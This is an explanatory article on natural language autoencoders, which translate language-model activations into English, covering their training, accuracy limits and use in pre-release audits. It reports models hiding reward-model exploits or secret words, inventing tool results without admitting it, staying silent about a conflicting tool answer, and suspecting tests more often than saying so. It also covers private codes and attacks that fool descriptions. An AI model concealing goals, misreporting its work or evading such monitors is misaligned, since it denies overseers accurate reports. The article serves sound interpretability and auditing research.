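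A natural language autoencoder uses a listener game to translate activations into English. The speaker describes an activation, the listener tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and researchers train both on how closely the result matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. Chalnev independently developed a closely related one at about the same time.

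### Describing and rebuilding an activation

The game uses three copies of one language model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations, all from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. The second, the speaker, receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where one token would go. It then writes a few short passages. The third, the listener, keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It reads the passages and produces a list of numbers the same length as the activation.

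The program scales activations to length 1, so only their direction matters. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one,

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 2 when the two lists are at right angles. The listener learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output towards the original. The speaker learns by RL, and its reward is higher when the loss is lower. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the speaker with GRPO.

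They report results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a listener that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect listener. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

Without further training, a copy of the model can't interpret an activation placed in its prompt and writes nonsense, so the researchers began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and noted what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each snippet. The speaker learned to write these notes from the corresponding activations, and the listener learned to produce the activations from the notes. Supervised training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and RL then raised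 it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require readable English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, an extreme case of language drift. The supervised start and a KL penalty keep the descriptions readable.

Honesty here means accurately reporting what a model represents, and no person labels any description true or false. If the reports were reliable, researchers could test for strict honesty by comparing what a model says with what it represents. The training produces a second model whose reports might expose the frozen model's lies, but it doesn't make the frozen model more honest. The reward also gives the second model little reason to express doubt, because a made-up detail lowers the reward only if it makes the listener's reconstruction less accurate.

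### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the other language well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

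The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested more often than it said so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this suspicion 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of these tokens mentioned a test. Because this rule is arbitrary, the percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for estimating how strongly Claude suspected a test.

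To check the measure, the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same. They also pushed Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of being in a test, and the measure moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an internal state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would respond to these changes the same way. The checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something connected with testing, but weaker evidence that they track a belief.

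Researchers can score descriptions more reliably when they have planted a secret in the model themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them, even with other tools for inspecting the model. However, the speaker began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it could have drawn on what it had already learned about the secret as well as on the activations.

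In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) largely avoid that problem. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that had each learned to conceal one secret word, and gave the differences to speakers that Anthropic had released. Those speakers were built from the original models, which had no secret word, yet their descriptions named the word for most of the concealing models. This worked even at points before the user's question, when the model had not yet written anything. On the harder task of detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, the method beat a baseline that used only the models' outputs but did worse than the best existing techniques.

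Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a case closer to everyday dishonesty. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests the model represented the result as fake. Scores on this test varied so much between training runs that they didn't use it to compare versions of the method.

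### True themes and false details

The descriptions that helped these auditors also contained many fabrications. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers advise reading for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

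*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately, using a listener that had played no part in the training, also a language model. For usefulness, the listener saw only the description and answered questions about the original text. For accuracy, it compared each claim in the description with the text. The table shows the range of results for Anthropic's four released autoencoders.

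| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions about the text answered correctly | 79% to 86% |
| True continuation picked from ten candidates | 97% to 99% |
| Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | 76% to 93% |

The last row somewhat overstates how much is false, because a description may correctly report what the model expects to come next, which the text so far can't support. Even so, a reader who took these descriptions at face value would learn the subject of the text but also believe a good deal that isn't in it.

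Training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during RL. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstruction improved. Denamganaï describes another team's robustness test that used deliberately implausible supervised notes. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. FVE is therefore a poor measure of how many claims are true.

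### Why a close match doesn't make each claim true

Šekrst and Geld use an example to show that the reward depends on whether the listener can identify the activation, not on whether the speaker is right about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be all the listener needs to find the right activation. If so, the description could instead claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change.

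Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a partial exception. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the match more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. Among false claims, deleting those related to the subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the listener rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims do best because they are usually closest. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the result doesn't show how the listener treats claims about the model's reasoning.

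Researchers can test such a claim by changing the activation and watching what the model does. When Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested it was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, had the listener turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This test relies on the model's behaviour, not on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Šekrst and Geld accept that this is better evidence, but point out that the test is hardest to apply where auditors most need it, because if a model is hiding a goal, nobody has an independent record of that goal to compare with the description.

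### A test with closely matched rivals

Denamganaï measured the gap directly in October 2026, using a released speaker and listener for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, he treated the speaker's description as the true account and compared it with eight rival accounts. The listener turned each account into an activation, and an account won if its activation was closer to the real one. Some rivals were descriptions of other conversations, and others were copies of the true account with one claim changed, such as a user asking about copyright instead of trademark compliance.

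| Rival account | True account wins | Extra error from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 320 of 320 | 23.86° |
| Same description with one false claim | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | about 50% | 0.05° |

The descriptions identified their activations perfectly in this test but barely separated a true account from a false one. The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7%, so the 95% confidence interval (47% to 73%) includes chance. Mechanical swaps, which don't necessarily make any claim false, scored almost exactly 50%, so the listener may have had a weak preference for the truth.

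One false word adds little error because it moves the rebuilt activation only slightly, and almost at right angles to the existing error. The rebuilt activation already misses the real one by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees. If that shift were exactly at right angles, the total error would be arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°), or 22.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added more error than the false word did, 1.78 degrees on average.

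The test favored the method because the listener compared each account with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. However, the listener might do better than 60.2% on claims that are true. Denamganaï had to assume that the speaker's own description was true, but most of the claims that Lek and colleagues checked from the released Qwen speaker had no support in the text. Where the original claim was false, the listener had no reason to prefer it to the rival. The test also covered only facts that anyone could check in the conversation, not plans or intentions.

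In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a similar insensitivity with a different test. He replaced 1,517 specific claims one at a time with false alternatives, and only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the match. The 2% figure is a lower bound, since the method also missed many details known to be in an activation. A probe, a small classifier that reads the activation directly, recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general subject, so some of the details may not be in the activation for the speaker to report.

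### Private codes and independent listeners

A speaker and listener that learn together could also use false statements as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

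Denamganaï expected the speaker and listener to share a private code but did not find one. He had a model that had not trained with them rewrite each description in other words. The typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as substituting a description from another conversation would have. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the listener depended more on word order than on the speaker's choice of words. Two details weaken this evidence against a private code. About 5% of the rewrites moved the activation more than 25% as far, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest. The rewriter was also the model whose activations the speaker describes, so the rewriter and speaker may share habits from before the joint training.

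A listener from outside the pair gives a stricter test. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin passed descriptions from one model's speaker to another model's listener. The descriptions were still usable, but switching listeners erased the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from RL. Anurin concluded that much of the success comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt, which any competent listener could use.

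Dingeto found private codes in a toy setting where he knew every fact. Small models read stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, and the speaker had to state what filled each blank. In all five standard training runs, the listener came to rely on some false statements, as if the speaker wrote "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp. Dingeto then replaced the listener with one that had never seen the speaker's messages. For the blanks with codes, the share of statements that affected the match between the rebuilt and original states fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still affected the match, which they would not have done if the new listener had merely been worse.

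These findings are compatible. Templates with few possible words may make a code easy to form, while a supervised start on varied English and a KL penalty may prevent one. Longer or stronger training could change that, so developers would need to repeat the swap for each new autoencoder. An outside listener also can't detect every error, because a plausible false detail in plain English means the same thing to both listeners.

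### Rewarding true claims

One remedy is to also reward the speaker for accuracy. After the usual training, Bazzani and Mossing ran another 50 rounds in which a judge model checked the description against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a speaker can avoid false claims by saying very little. The judge can check only claims about the text, so it is unclear whether the speaker also became more truthful about the model's reasoning.

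They also found that results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training on the match. After that, the match kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written. Giving the speaker activations from 28 layers instead of one helped it report concepts represented early in the network.

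Lek and colleagues identify a different weakness in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the speaker says only "horizontal". The listener can still only guess, because left and right cancel out, and its expected loss is 2 with or without the hint. The speaker therefore gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the listener a version of the activation blurred with random noise and has it remove the noise. If the blurred version lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is now enough for the listener to identify "right". On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. The reward still doesn't check claims against the text, so it can favour a false claim that helps the listener.

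Dingeto rewarded the speaker for claims that affect how closely the rebuilt state matches the original. The speaker learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging sentences, but a separate check showed no increase in the number of specific claims that mattered to the listener. Denamganaï suggests training the speaker and listener to distinguish true accounts from similar false ones, as in the discriminative games with pictures. He hasn't tested this, and it would require knowing which accounts are true.

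### Making the model easier to read

Dingeto's own remedy changes the model under study, not the speaker. His method, RECAP, adds small predictors to that model during its training, which must recover chosen facts from its activations. The model then minimises

language-modelling loss + *w* × prediction loss,

where *w* sets how much the predictors count. This gives the model a reason to store the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

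In the toy setting, new speakers trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. Dingeto then applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, where the chosen facts were which words from a set had appeared in the recent text. About 45% of the words a new speaker reported had in fact appeared, compared with 6% without RECAP. The speaker still conveyed less than a probe could recover, so Dingeto recommends checking its claims with a probe. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without it.

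The probe also withstood an attack on the descriptions. An adversary replaced true words with false ones, choosing the changes that best preserved the match, which removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. The probe still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the model without RECAP fell to 0.51, about chance. The probe could therefore catch a speaker that had learned to deceive, even if its descriptions passed the rebuilding test.

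That protection covers only the facts developers chose in advance. For words outside that set, the RECAP probe was no better than the ordinary one. The benefit also faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stayed in place. A model can store a fact in readable form without using it in its decisions. The predictors also need correct labels, which are easy to produce for words in a text but much harder to obtain for a hidden plan.
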